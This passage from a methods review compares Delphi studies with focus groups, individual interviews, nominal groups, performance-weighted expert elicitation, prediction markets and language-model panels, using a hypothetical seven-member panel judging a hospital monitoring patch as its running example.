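Dalkey chose almanac questions because students did not know the answers but could work towards them from other things they knew, much as an expert does with a forecast. The later forecasting experiment supports this comparison, since feedback worked at least as well there. Brockhoff's results with bankers count against it. He ranked the members of each group by their accuracy on facts and again by their accuracy on forecasts, and the correlation between the two rankings was negative in three of the four groups, including −0.39 in the group of seven. These figures are very uncertain because there were so few people and questions, but they do not support choosing forecasters by testing their knowledge of facts.

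The patch panel may gain more from exchanging reasons than the students or the bankers did. Brockhoff conceded that people from a single discipline have relatively little to teach one another. The nurse and the sensor engineer know quite different things, and the experiments hardly tested groups like theirs. The forecasts in these experiments also mostly came due within six months, whereas a technology panel may be looking years ahead, which leaves more room for a shared bias such as specialists' optimism.

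Some findings are clearly specific to the task. Students answered almanac questions most accurately when they had about 30 seconds for each, but Dalkey warned against applying this result to more complex estimates. The finding that feedback increases agreement more than accuracy seems more likely to hold for other tasks, because it appeared with both facts and forecasts, and because doctors rating treatments also moved towards their group's median.

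None of the experiments tested ratings of importance, which have no true answer. Dalkey proposed three indirect checks for value judgements: the ratings should not be spread evenly across the scale or piled up at both ends, they should converge after feedback, and two similar groups should reach similar judgements. Convergence is a weak check because his own students readily converged on wrong answers. Ratings piled up at both ends may also reflect a real disagreement about values. Comparing two similar groups is more informative, but it requires recruiting a second panel.

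## Delphi compared with focus groups, interviews and structured meetings

Most experiments on Delphi groups used questions with numerical answers. Someone studying a new technology also wants to know what the issues are and why experts see them differently. Researchers more often use focus groups or interviews to find this out. The seven panellists in the patch study could have met for an afternoon, or each been interviewed by telephone, instead of answering questionnaires for weeks.

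### How a focus group works

A focus group usually has six to ten members, who answer a moderator's open questions and respond to one another aloud. For example, the ward doctor might say that the patch would give earlier warning of deterioration, and the nurse might reply that nobody would be free to act on it at three in the morning. The moderator asks what would have to change, and the doctor suggests that the patch may make sense only in hospitals with an emergency team on call at night. Neither of them had thought of that condition before the discussion. A Delphi study could also have produced it, but only if the organisers had passed on the nurse's remark and the doctor had written a reply.

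Baillie's *Exchanging focus groups for individual interviews when collecting qualitative data* explains that in an interview, the researcher's questions set the agenda and the data come from a dialogue between two people. The textbook chapter *Focus Groups* warns against treating a group as a way to interview more people. What each member says depends on who else is there, so a group of seven provides one discussion rather than seven interviews. The number of members who voice an opinion is a poor guide to how many hold it, because those who agree often just nod.

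The researchers record, transcribe and code the session. Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, describe a typical procedure in which analysts look for themes in the transcripts, define each one in a codebook and mark the passages where it occurs. In two of the three interview studies they reanalysed, two analysts coded every transcript separately and then discussed their differences. The result is a set of themes with quotations, with no ratings from which to calculate a median.

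| | Delphi | Focus group | Separate interviews | Nominal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Panellists don't know who gave which answer | None within the group | Participants don't hear one another | Ideas are open, votes are private |
| Dominance by one person | Limited | Depends on the moderator | None among participants | Limited by taking turns |
| Depth of reasons | Often a sentence or two | High, if members question one another | High, if the interviewer probes | Brief explanations |
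| Chance to revise | Built in | Informal, and in public | Only in a second interview | Sometimes a second vote |
| Time and cost | Weeks or months, but no travel | One session, then transcription and coding | One session each, then transcription and coding | About two hours for one question |
| Dropout | Grows with each round | People who don't turn up | Missed appointments, which are easy to rearrange | People who don't turn up |
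| Output | Ratings, their spread, short reasons | Themes and quotations | Themes and quotations | A ranked list |

Some authors use "focus group" more broadly. *Focus group methods* (Sutton and Arnold, 2013), a paper on studying new technology in accounting, discusses nominal and Delphi groups alongside ordinary interactive ones, so readers have to check which method a "focus group" study used.

Researchers who prefer the Delphi method usually cite social pressure in face-to-face groups as their reason. *Reconsidering Planning and Management of Medical Devices Procurement in Public Health Services*, a study of medical-device purchasing in Cyprus, used a two-round Delphi instead of focus groups for this reason. The concern applies to the patch panel, whose hospital buyer may be reluctant to criticise the product in front of its engineer. Critics, however, say that a Delphi questionnaire gives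 panellists too little room to explain themselves.

### Direct comparisons with focus groups

Brüggen and Willems (2009), in *A critical comparison of offline focus groups, online focus groups and e-Delphi*, compared the three methods in market research. The face-to-face focus groups had the greatest depth and breadth and were the most efficient. The e-Delphi, a Delphi study run online, produced very elaborate and fairly deep answers that conveyed respondents' feelings and attitudes well. The online focus groups were rather superficial, although experts valued their spontaneity.

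This counts against the Delphi method as a way of exploring a subject, but it doesn't show whether Delphi ratings or forecasts are better than a focus group's conclusions. The e-Delphi went deeper than the online groups, although both were run over the internet, so the time people have to think and write may matter as much as whether they meet.

Typing has some advantages even in a live discussion. In *Online focus groups*, Reid and Reid had 16 groups of three undergraduates discuss one topic face to face and another by computer. The students made more contributions when they talked, but they generated more ideas per contribution when they typed. The typed remarks therefore contained less padding, but the typed discussions did not necessarily produce more ideas in total.

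Few studies make this kind of comparison. Brüggen and Willems complained that little research compared online with offline qualitative methods, and market research differs considerably from asking a panel of specialists to judge a device. The nearest substitute is the larger body of work on focus groups and individual interviews, since panellists in the opening round of a Delphi, like interviewees, answer alone.

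### The same questions, asked together and apart

*Comparing focus groups and individual interviews* (Guest, Namey and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised experiment on the two methods in Durham, North Carolina. According to *Learning about focus groups from an RCT*, a post by one of their colleagues at the research organisation FHI 360, the team assigned 310 African American men to 40 focus groups and interviewed another 40 alone. The same woman conducted every session, using the same 13 questions about health.

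The men named the most common health problems in the local African American community in answer to one question. The 40 interviews produced 31 problems and the 40 groups produced 32, with 36 different problems across both. FHI 360 concludes that focus groups are an inefficient way to make a long list, because the interviews yielded 0.78 problems per man and the groups only 0.10.

Those ratios exaggerate the difference because, in either format, later participants mostly repeat what earlier ones have said. The team would hardly have found 240 problems by interviewing all 310 men alone, since they found only 36 in the whole experiment. Still, 40 men answering separately matched the list from nearly eight times as many men in groups.

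The team also counted how often men volunteered sensitive facts about themselves. All ten kinds of disclosure came up more often in the groups, and two came up only there. Men raised mental illness 15 times in the groups and 6 times in the interviews. FHI 360 treats the higher counts as a clear advantage for focus groups, which is true per session. But the groups produced fewer mentions of mental illness per man, about 5 for every 100 men, against 15 for every 100 interviewed alone. The interviewer was white, which may have made the men more guarded when alone with her, so the gap per man might have been wider with a different interviewer.

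Organisers with only seven experts should care about how much they learn from each one, because they can hold more sessions but can't easily find more experts. The patch study also involves sensitive information, such as a nurse's admission that the ward silences its monitors. On these figures, the organisers would do better to ask each panellist separately.

Individual interviews also seem to be more cost-effective than focus groups. NNLM (2016), a US network of medical libraries, summarises an analysis by Namey and colleagues that found this consistently. For the patch panel, seven one-hour interviews would take seven hours of the experts' time and seven of the interviewer's. A two-hour focus group would take 14 hours of the experts' time but only two of the moderator's. Since the experts' time is the scarce resource, interviews seem more efficient here as well.

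### When new themes stop appearing

Qualitative researchers usually justify the size of a study by saying that it reached saturation, the point at which further interviews add little or nothing new. Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, reviewed 23 articles that tested when this happens. Apart from a few unusual cases, the studies reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews or 4 to 8 focus groups.

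The Durham study used both interviews and focus groups on the same subject, so the two methods can be compared. Interviews with 16 men were enough to reach 90 per cent of the codes. *How Many Focus Groups Are Enough?* (Guest, Namey and McKenna, 2017) analysed the focus groups, and Hennink and Kaiser report that it took 4.3 groups on average to reach the same share. With nearly eight men per group, that is about 33 men. The focus groups therefore needed roughly a quarter as many sessions as the interviews but twice as many people.

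Almost all of these studies needed more than seven people, but seven can still identify many of the themes. Guest, Namey and Chen found that six or seven interviews typically produced about 80 per cent of the themes in two fairly uniform samples, the Durham men and a set of American mothers. In a more varied sample of women in Kenya and South Africa, eight interviews produced only about 62 per cent. The patch panel is varied by design, so the lower figure is probably more applicable.

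Even that figure may be too high, because the percentages are shares of what 40 to 60 interviews found, and it is unknown what another 40 would have added. In *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed five studies in which patients or doctors gave interviews online. Reaching 90 per cent of the codes took 15 to 23 interviews, but new codes kept appearing until the last or nearly the last interview, even in a study with 70 interviews.

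Finding an issue also takes fewer people than understanding it. In one study of HIV care in Hennink and Kaiser's review, nine interviews were enough to identify 91 per cent of the codes, but the researchers needed 16 to 24 before further interviews stopped adding to their understanding of what the codes meant. After seven questionnaires, the patch organisers may know that "cost" is a limitation without knowing whether the panellists mean the price of the patch or the nurses' time.

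#### Written answers

An interviewer can follow up a thin answer by asking "What else?", which a questionnaire can't do, and studies of written answers suggest that this makes a large difference. *Point of data saturation was assessed using resampling methods* describes a simulation based on patients' answers to open survey questions about the burden of their treatment. It took 150 patients to find 92 per cent of the themes. After 30 patients, the next one still had a 32 per cent chance of adding a new theme, and after 100 the chance was 12 per cent. A narrower question would need fewer people, because the subject was broad and patients' lives differ, but seven written answers are still a very small sample.

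The 28 listing tasks that Weller and colleagues analysed show how much the instructions matter. Ten people named 95 per cent of the most prominent ideas when they listed everything they could think of, but only 53 per cent when the analysis kept three answers each. The results also depended on the subject. The 33 people who listed fruits gave 22 each on average, but only 62 different ones in total. The 36 people who said what makes a good team leader gave fewer than seven answers each but 151 different ones in total, and only a third of them gave the most common answer, "good listener". A question about the limitations of a new device is surely more like the question about team leaders.

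*Shaping learning objectives for biomedical artificial intelligence* is a rare example that involves new technology. It asked 21 people to suggest educational uses for software that visualises cells. They gave an average of 4.4 uses each and 25 different uses in total, all of which had appeared by the eleventh response. Seven people drawn at random from the 21 would have named at most about 20 of the 25 on average, and fewer if some uses were much more popular than others.

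#### Checking a panel of seven

Guest, Namey and Chen propose a simple rule for deciding when to stop interviewing. Researchers count the themes in the first four interviews, then count how many new ones the next two or three add. In their worked example, the first four interviews contain 37 themes and the next two add 7, or 19 per cent of 37, so the researchers continue. They can stop once a pair of interviews adds 5 per cent or less.

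The patch organisers could apply this to the opening round. If the first four questionnaires contained 18 issues and the other three added 6, the proportion of new material would be 33 per cent (6 ÷ 18), far too high to stop. This percentage depends on which questionnaires they read first, but they can avoid that problem by counting the issues that only one panellist raised. If there were 14 such issues among the 24, the last questionnaire read would have added two new issues on average (14 ÷ 7), and an eighth person with a similar background would probably add nearly two more.

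Reaching saturation quickly isn't always a good sign. Weller and colleagues found that it came sooner when people gave less information, and Squire and colleagues found that it came sooner with more structured questions. If seven busy experts each write only three obvious points, they may appear to have exhausted the subject when they haven't.

Sim, Saunders and colleagues (2018), in *Can sample size in qualitative research be determined a priori?*, argue that every way of fixing sample size in advance rests on questionable assumptions. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (2026) describes an alternative called information power, under which a study needs fewer people if its aim is narrow, its participants closely match the question and the dialogue with them is strong. The patch panel's members match its question well, but a written opening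 round allows little dialogue. The organisers could fix this by telephoning the panellists.

### The nominal group technique

A nominal group is a meeting with strict rules about when people may talk. *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* (McMillan, King and Tully, 2016) reports that groups have ranged from 2 to 14 people and cites a recommended maximum of seven, so the method suits a panel like the one for the patch. The group deals with one or two questions, which the organisers send out beforehand.

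1. Everyone thinks in silence for up to 20 minutes and writes down ideas.
2. The facilitator goes round the table, and each person offers one idea per turn until nobody has any left. The facilitator writes the ideas on a board word for word, and nobody discusses them. This can take half an hour.
3. The group discusses each idea to make sure that everyone understands it, and may merge, reword or drop ideas. This can take another half-hour. People don't have to agree with an idea for it to stay on the board.
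4. Each person privately picks the most important ideas, commonly five, and gives 5 points to the first, 4 to the second and so on. The facilitator adds up the points and shows the group the totals.

The silent start prevents the first speaker from setting the direction, and taking turns gives quiet members as many chances to speak as talkative ones. But everyone knows whose idea is whose, and only the vote is private. McMillan and colleagues note that people with less power may still hold back, so organisers usually run separate groups for people of different status, such as patients and pharmacists. Putting the patch's nurse, doctor and regulator in one group would go against this advice.

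The totals can also hide how widely an idea is supported. If three of seven people give an idea 5 points and the others leave it out, it scores 15. An idea that all seven rank fourth, for 2 points each, scores 14. The totals are almost equal, although the first idea has strong support from a minority and the second has mild support from everyone. Organisers should report how many people chose each idea as well as its points. Some nominal groups discuss the totals and then vote again, which lets members revise their judgements, as Delphi studies do by design.

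*A comparison of formal consensus methods used for developing clinical guidelines* compares nominal groups with Delphi groups that rated the same treatments. It appears to draw on Carpenter and colleagues' experiment, in which some groups met between their two ratings and the others worked only by post. Ratings from the two methods showed no overall difference in how well they matched the research evidence.

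The nominal groups agreed more closely, but they had already done so in the first round, before anyone had met. Some of the difference must therefore have come from who was in the groups rather than from the meetings.

### Four methods on one task

Graefe and Armstrong (2011), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, randomly assigned 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania to 44 groups, 11 for each method. Nearly all the groups had four to six members, so the experiment is unusually relevant to small panels. Each group had an hour to estimate ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000, given that it was 4.1 per cent in 1900.

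People in the ordinary meetings discussed the questions and settled on answers. Members of the nominal groups estimated alone, talked, and estimated alone again. The Delphi groups used software that showed everyone's estimates and comments after the first of two rounds. In the prediction markets, students traded contracts whose final value depended on the correct answer, so the price served as the group's estimate.

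| Method | Average error, in percentage points | Gain over the average of members' first estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 0.54 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 | 0.41 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary meetings | 7.21 | Not measured |

The differences in error between the four methods were not statistically significant. Only the Delphi groups did significantly better than a plain average of their members' first estimates, and their gain was small, about half a percentage point. Most of the benefit came from averaging, as the probability formulas would predict.

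The Delphi groups' lead over meetings is also less solid than it appears from the averages. Each had the smaller error on five of the ten questions. Delphi's overall advantage came mainly from three questions, especially one about overweight children, on which the Delphi groups were nearly 10 points closer to the correct answer. Earlier research is no more decisive. Graefe and Armstrong cite one study in which nominal groups were more accurate than Delphi groups and two that found no difference. They also exclude two studies from Rowe and Wright's tally of Delphi against ordinary discussion because those studies didn't measure accuracy on numerical questions. Without them, Delphi leads by only three studies to one.

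After the task, the students rated their group and its method on seven-point scales. The nominal groups received the best ratings on most points, including satisfaction and effectiveness, and ordinary meetings usually came second. Delphi members reported the most disagreement but also the most confidence in their group's answers, and they felt freer to participate than members of ordinary meetings did. Members of ordinary meetings had the least confidence in their group's answers, although they thought their groups had cooperated well.

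Participants' satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy, as Graefe and Armstrong point out, but it affects whether people return for another round and accept the result. Boje and Murnighan's students had similar preferences, rating nominal groups highest for effectiveness, satisfaction and freedom to participate, and Delphi only slightly above working alone.

The task probably favoured the meetings. The students were of equal status and none had special knowledge, so little was lost if a dominant member kept a quieter one from speaking. Graefe and Armstrong expect structured methods to do better when each person knows something that the others don't, but their experiment didn't test this.

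### Combining the methods

Organisers often add interviews or group discussions to a Delphi study so that panellists can explain their reasoning more fully, and the timing determines how much anonymity the panel loses. *Using the Delphi Approach to Identify Priority Areas for Health Visiting Practice* describes a modified Delphi that replaces the opening questionnaire with face-to-face interviews or focus groups. If a panel of seven starts with a focus group, all the members learn who the others are and what they think. When the feedback later reports that one person rated an item 2, everybody can guess who it was. That person already has a public position to defend, even though the ratings are still submitted privately.

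Interviews at the start have no such drawback, because only the interviewer hears the answers.

*Health assessments of refugee minors arriving in Norway* reports a modified Delphi in which health professionals completed two rounds online and the third round was a focus group. The organisers gave up anonymity in the third round because a classical Delphi doesn't let participants discuss or elaborate their views. Holding the discussion last keeps it from influencing the private ratings, but only if the organisers publish those ratings unchanged and use the discussion to explain them. If the group can reach a new conclusion in the discussion, the last round is an ordinary meeting. The RAND/UCLA method deals with this by having panellists rate again in private after they meet.

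A Delphi can also draw out more reasons without a meeting. *Exploring perceived barriers, drivers, impacts and the need for evaluation*, a modified Delphi on public involvement in health research, did not seek consensus. Its organisers asked panellists to explain why they held or endorsed a view, and looked for conflict as well as agreement. This preserves anonymity but relies on people being willing to write at length.

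### Which method for which aim

To find the issues, the patch organisers should interview the seven panellists separately and ask each for a complete list. If time remains, interviewing someone new, such as a patient, is likely to add more than interviewing the panellists again.

Separate interviews will also reveal most of the reasons. A focus group is worth the loss of anonymity when the reasons depend on one another, as with the doctor's early warning and the nurse's empty corridor. It works best on a few disputed items, after the panel has rated them. McMillan and colleagues likewise recommend focus groups for exploring an issue in depth, and methods that include a vote for choosing between answers.

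If the hospitals need a short list of priorities by the end of the week, a nominal group can produce one in about two hours, provided that all seven can attend and none of them is another's boss. Even a two-round Delphi can take 30 days or more, but it collects private ratings on every item, whereas a nominal group's members usually score only their top few.

A focus group is the wrong method for showing agreement, because people who stay silent may agree, be bored or be afraid to contradict the last speaker. A Delphi study records what each panellist thinks of each item. McMillan and colleagues recommend it for guidelines partly because it can include more people than a face-to-face meeting, which gives the result more authority. A panel of only seven doesn't have that advantage, and a nominal group with a private vote on every item would show agreement about as well.

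## Delphi compared with scored forecasts, markets and simulated panels

When a Delphi panel rates an item 7 out of 9, nobody can later prove the rating wrong. Other methods ask experts for a probability, or for a range that should contain the true figure. Organisers can compare these answers with the facts, and some do so before deciding how much to trust each expert.

Even a well-run Delphi usually shows only how far panellists differ from one another, not how sure each one is. Seven people who all expect 40 per cent of the patch's alarms to be false might each be nearly certain or just guessing. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* claims that the Delphi method tries to eliminate uncertainty by forcing experts to agree, but this is unfair to the RAND/UCLA method, which does not force agreement.

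In methods where experts give ranges, organisers often choose to keep the panel small. Answering the questions can take each expert several hours, and organisers focus on measuring or improving each expert's judgement rather than recruiting more people.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke set out the best-known of these methods in 1991. Experts answer the questions that the organisers care about, along with test questions from the same field to which only the organisers know the answers. For a test question, the patch panel might estimate what percentage of one hospital's glucose sensor alarms were false last March.

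For each question, an expert usually gives three numbers. The true figure should have a 5 per cent chance of being below the first, a 50 per cent chance of being below the second and a 95 per cent chance of being below the third. These numbers create four intervals, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true answers. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) gives the formulas for the two scores based on these intervals.

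The calibration score measures whether the true answers fall in the intervals as often as they should. If N is the number of test questions, sₖ the share of true answers in interval k and pₖ the share that should be there, the organisers calculate

T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

T is 0 for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. The organisers calculate it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is only an approximation when there are few questions.

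The information score rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the organisers set a span that extends slightly beyond all the experts' numbers and the true answer. If rₖ is the fraction of the span that interval k covers, the expert's information on that question is Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ), and the organisers average this over the questions. On a span from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 20, 30 and 50 scores 0.86. One who answers 5, 40 and 90 scores 0.03, because the range from 5 to 90 covers most of the span.

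An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off. In practice, calibration affects the weight much more. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, from a World Health Organization study of foodborne disease, describes even a twofold difference in information as very noticeable, whereas calibration scores can differ by a factor of several hundred. An expert therefore can't gain much weight by giving narrow ranges that turn out to be wrong.

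### Seven experts, scored

Suppose the patch panel answers ten test questions. The second column shows how many true answers fell in each of the panellist's four intervals, from lowest to highest. The information scores are made up, and the other scores follow from the formulas.

| Panellist | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device regulator | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.9 | 48% |
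| Lactate researcher | 1, 5, 4, 0 | 0.68 | 0.6 | 26% |
| Safety researcher | 0, 3, 5, 2 | 0.24 | 1.0 | 16% |
| Ward doctor | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 8% |
| Intensive-care nurse | 1, 1, 5, 3 | 0.017 | 1.4 | 2% |
| Sensor engineer | 0, 2, 4, 4 | 0.006 | 1.9 | 0.7% |
| Hospital buyer | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.6 | 0.2% |

The engineer gave the narrowest ranges, but four of the ten true figures were above them. Six true figures fell outside the buyer's ranges, three above and three below, when only about one should have. The lactate researcher was unsure of the figures but gave ranges wide enough to reflect that, and so received a quarter of the weight.

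The organisers then combine the panellists' probabilities. Suppose the panellists, in the order of the table, put the chance that most of the patch's alarms will be false at 60, 40, 70, 50, 80, 5 and 20 per cent. The plain average is 46 per cent, and the weighted average is 55 per cent.

A single question can change these weights substantially. If one true figure had been just above the regulator's range instead of just inside it, the regulator's calibration would have fallen from 0.83 to 0.31. The regulator's weight would have dropped to 26 per cent, and the lactate researcher's would have been the largest, at 37 per cent.

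The nurse's weight of 2 per cent reflects how well the nurse puts numbers on uncertainty. The nurse may still know more than anyone about why staff silence monitors, so the organisers should use these weights only for numerical estimates, not to decide which issues go on the list.

### Whether the weights help on new questions

Real experts do badly on these tests. Calleo reanalysed 45 published studies with 453 experts, about ten per study, who had each answered 7 to 21 test questions. Three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05.

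This is a reason to use several experts, though not a great many. If each expert independently had a 24.9 per cent chance of scoring 0.05 or higher, a panel of four would have a 68 per cent chance of including at least one such expert, a panel of seven 87 per cent and a panel of ten 94 per cent. But whole panels can be poorly calibrated. In one of the 45 studies, on political violence, all 15 experts who answered every test question scored below 0.001.

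The early evidence for performance weights was weaker than it looked. They beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison used Cooke's own formula to score the results, and used the same test questions that had set the weights. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke report that performance weights also won all but one of the comparisons in 33 later studies when scored on the questions that had set the weights.

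Cross-validation deals with the second problem. Eggstaff and colleagues divided the test questions from each of 62 studies into two parts in every possible way, then set the weights with one part and tested them on the other. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, by researchers who had used Cooke's model to study sea-level rise, presents the results as clear support for performance weights. But Eggstaff and colleagues still used Cooke's combined score for the comparison, so the first problem remained. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that researchers can rarely check the weights against the questions a study was really about.

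Calleo used a different measure of error in a simulation with eight experts and 20 test questions. Weighting the experts by performance, without a cut-off, reduced the error on new questions by 13 to 19 per cent compared with equal weights. When the organisers chose the cut-off that gave the best score on the test questions, as they usually do, most of this benefit disappeared because nearly all the weight went to one or two experts and the advantage of averaging was lost. The simulated experts had fixed strengths and weaknesses, so the simulation can't show how consistently real experts perform from one question to the next.

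This concentration is a serious drawback for a small panel. In a six-expert study of oil markets and economic growth, the standard method gave all the weight to one expert, whose calibration score was only 0.011.

Similar test questions are another weakness. Eight of the questions in the political violence study asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. An unexpected worldwide surge would have made an expert wrong on all eight. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 test questions in three such studies were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones, although the figure depends on the assumptions. The patch panel would have the same problem if all ten questions came from one hospital's alarm log.

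Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, cite several studies in which equal weights did about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse. For seven experts and ten test questions, it seems sensible to use performance weights without a cut-off and to print the equal-weight result beside the performance-weighted one. If the two results differ a lot, readers should know which panellist caused the difference.

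### The IDEA protocol and the Sheffield framework

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is designed to improve experts' estimates instead of weighting them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) calls it a modified Delphi process, in which experts study the background material and privately give a first estimate with reasons. They then discuss the points on which they differ most and privately give a second estimate, and the organisers combine the results. The protocol resembles the RAND/UCLA method but uses numerical estimates instead of ratings.

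For each question, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the first two. This last step is meant to reduce overconfidence, because experts choose a range first and then judge how likely it is to contain the truth. Suppose the nurse expects 60 per cent of alarms to be false, gives a range of 30 to 80, and is 70 per cent confident in it. Organisers can stretch all the experts' ranges to the same confidence level before comparing them. Stretching the nurse's range in proportion to reach 90 per cent gives about 21 to 86.

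The Sheffield framework (SHELF) also begins with private judgements and a discussion, but the group must then agree on a single probability distribution. A facilitator asks what an impartial observer who had heard the whole discussion would reasonably believe. The agreed distribution is supported by an argument, but reaching agreement brings back the social pressure that Delphi's inventors wanted to avoid, and the result depends heavily on the facilitator.

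Sheffield workshops usually have about four to eight experts, few enough for a facilitator to question each of them closely. Users of the IDEA protocol sometimes recruit more people and split them into smaller groups. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, on the grounds that groups of more than five tend not to make full use of everyone's opinion. They call this best practice but give no experimental evidence for it. It fits what Brockhoff saw among the German bankers, some of whom hardly spoke in groups of eight and ten. These limits concern how many people can hold a useful discussion, not how many it takes to represent a field.

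### Seven experts on a risk from AI

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues used the protocol to estimate one risk from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They asked how likely a criminal group using a language model would be to create working malware for an attack on a large company. Forecasters in another study put the chance at 25 per cent without a language model.

The experts saw five hacking puzzles from Cybench, a standard test of AI systems' security skills. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts assumed it was the hardest one the model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

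The organisers invited 20 people. Eleven accepted, but two of them could not attend and two left halfway through, so seven finished. The organisers divided the experts into two discussion groups and later excluded answers from two people who had misread the question. The published estimates for the three hardest puzzles come from only five people.

| Fastest human time | Final estimates, group A | Final estimates, group B |
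|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28, 28, 28, 29% | 25.5, 25.5, 30% |
| 42 minutes | 35, 41, 45, 45% | 27, 28, 28% |
| 123 minutes | 32, 40, 45% | 30, 30% |
| 244 minutes | 55, 60, 60% | 33, 33% |
| 330 minutes | 70, 70, 75% | 38, 38% |

The average estimate for the hardest puzzle is 58 per cent, but all five experts' estimates are at least 12 points away from it. None of the five falls within the study's headline range of 40 to 65 per cent for a model that could solve all of Cybench.

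The two groups had different reasons. Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that puzzles are neat and isolated, while real malware involves many connected problems. These reasons are more useful than the average because researchers could test them by measuring how much a model helps people with a realistic task.

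The discussions probably widened the gap. The groups were already far apart on the hardest puzzle before they discussed it, but they had held four discussions by then. One member of group B wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard the puzzle was to whether it resembled a real network. The five estimates are therefore closer to two independent opinions than to five. The organisers would have reported about 72 per cent if they had run only group A, and 38 per cent with only group B.

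A larger follow-up, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), also had a small panel. Of the 43 experts approached to make estimates about a ransomware attack, nine were recruited. The full model required up to 50 estimates from each person, with reasons and ranges. The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One gave a figure that was a third of the starting value the organisers had supplied, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

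Such panels are small partly because few people qualify. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that only people who know both the risk and AI development can make useful estimates, and that very few do. Broader criteria allow much larger panels. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which two years in a relevant job was enough to qualify. The experts estimated how severe various harms would be over five years, and 79 per cent of them completed all three rounds.

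### Prediction markets and forecasting panels

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, such as £1, if an event happens. A price of 30p can be read as a 30 per cent chance. Anyone with better information can make money by trading, which moves the price. Organisers of large forecasting panels instead collect probabilities from hundreds or thousands of people and score them when the result is known. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Organisers can then give more weight to people with good records.

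Scored forecasts and markets both need many questions that can be settled soon and without argument. Questions about a new technology rarely qualify. "The patch will transform ward care" has no definite answer, so nobody could pay out on it. A ten-year question can be precise, but forecasters get no feedback for ten years, and traders have to tie up their money. If traders could earn 5 per cent a year elsewhere, a contract certain to pay £1 in ten years would be worth only 61p today, so its price would not equal the probability.

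Many questions about technology are also conditional. If no hospital buys the patch, nobody will learn whether staff would have ignored its alarms. And seven specialists are too few for an active market. Even on questions with known answers, the small student markets in Graefe and Armstrong's experiment did no better than Delphi groups.

The patch organisers could still score their panellists' forecasts by including a few items whose outcomes will be known within a year, such as whether the manufacturer will have published a trial, and recording what each panellist predicts.

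### Language models as panellists

Researchers have been running Delphi studies with language models in place of human panellists since at least 2023. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran panels of five simulated experts, each with a different professional background in its instructions. One copy of the model might answer as a malware analyst and another as a compliance officer.

They first tested the panels on figures they could check. The panels received the success rates of various AI agents on security tasks, with one result removed, and had to estimate the missing figure. Panels run on two leading models from 2025, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.3 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. But the panels judged their own uncertainty poorly. Across all the models and tests, the ranges they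 gave as plausible contained the true figure only 39 to 80 per cent of the time.

Lorenz and Fritz then compared the simulated panels with human ones, including those in the seven-person malware study. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by 5 points on average, while groups A and B differed from each other by 16.6. The closeness to group A is weak evidence of accuracy, since the two human groups can't both be right. In the comparison with a study of melting ice sheets, the simulated panels' median estimate of sea-level rise for 2050 under high warming was about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120.

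Murray, Quarks and colleagues compared simulated experts with human experts. They found that the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6 per cent of the humans', but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more closely than the humans did.

That agreement comes partly from using one model. When Lorenz and Fritz gave the same model different professional backgrounds, its first estimates differed by 2.4 points on average. When they gave different models the same background, the estimates differed by 4.8 points. After feedback, the difference between backgrounds shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. Assigning a model different backgrounds therefore adds little variety, and little of it remains after a second round.

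Other studies rely entirely on job descriptions. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a panel of 50 simulated experts in 40 roles, all copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) used the same model for the organiser and every panellist through five rounds. Such panels avoid dropout and fatigue. But if the correlation between the copies' errors were 0.8, 50 copies would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent experts.

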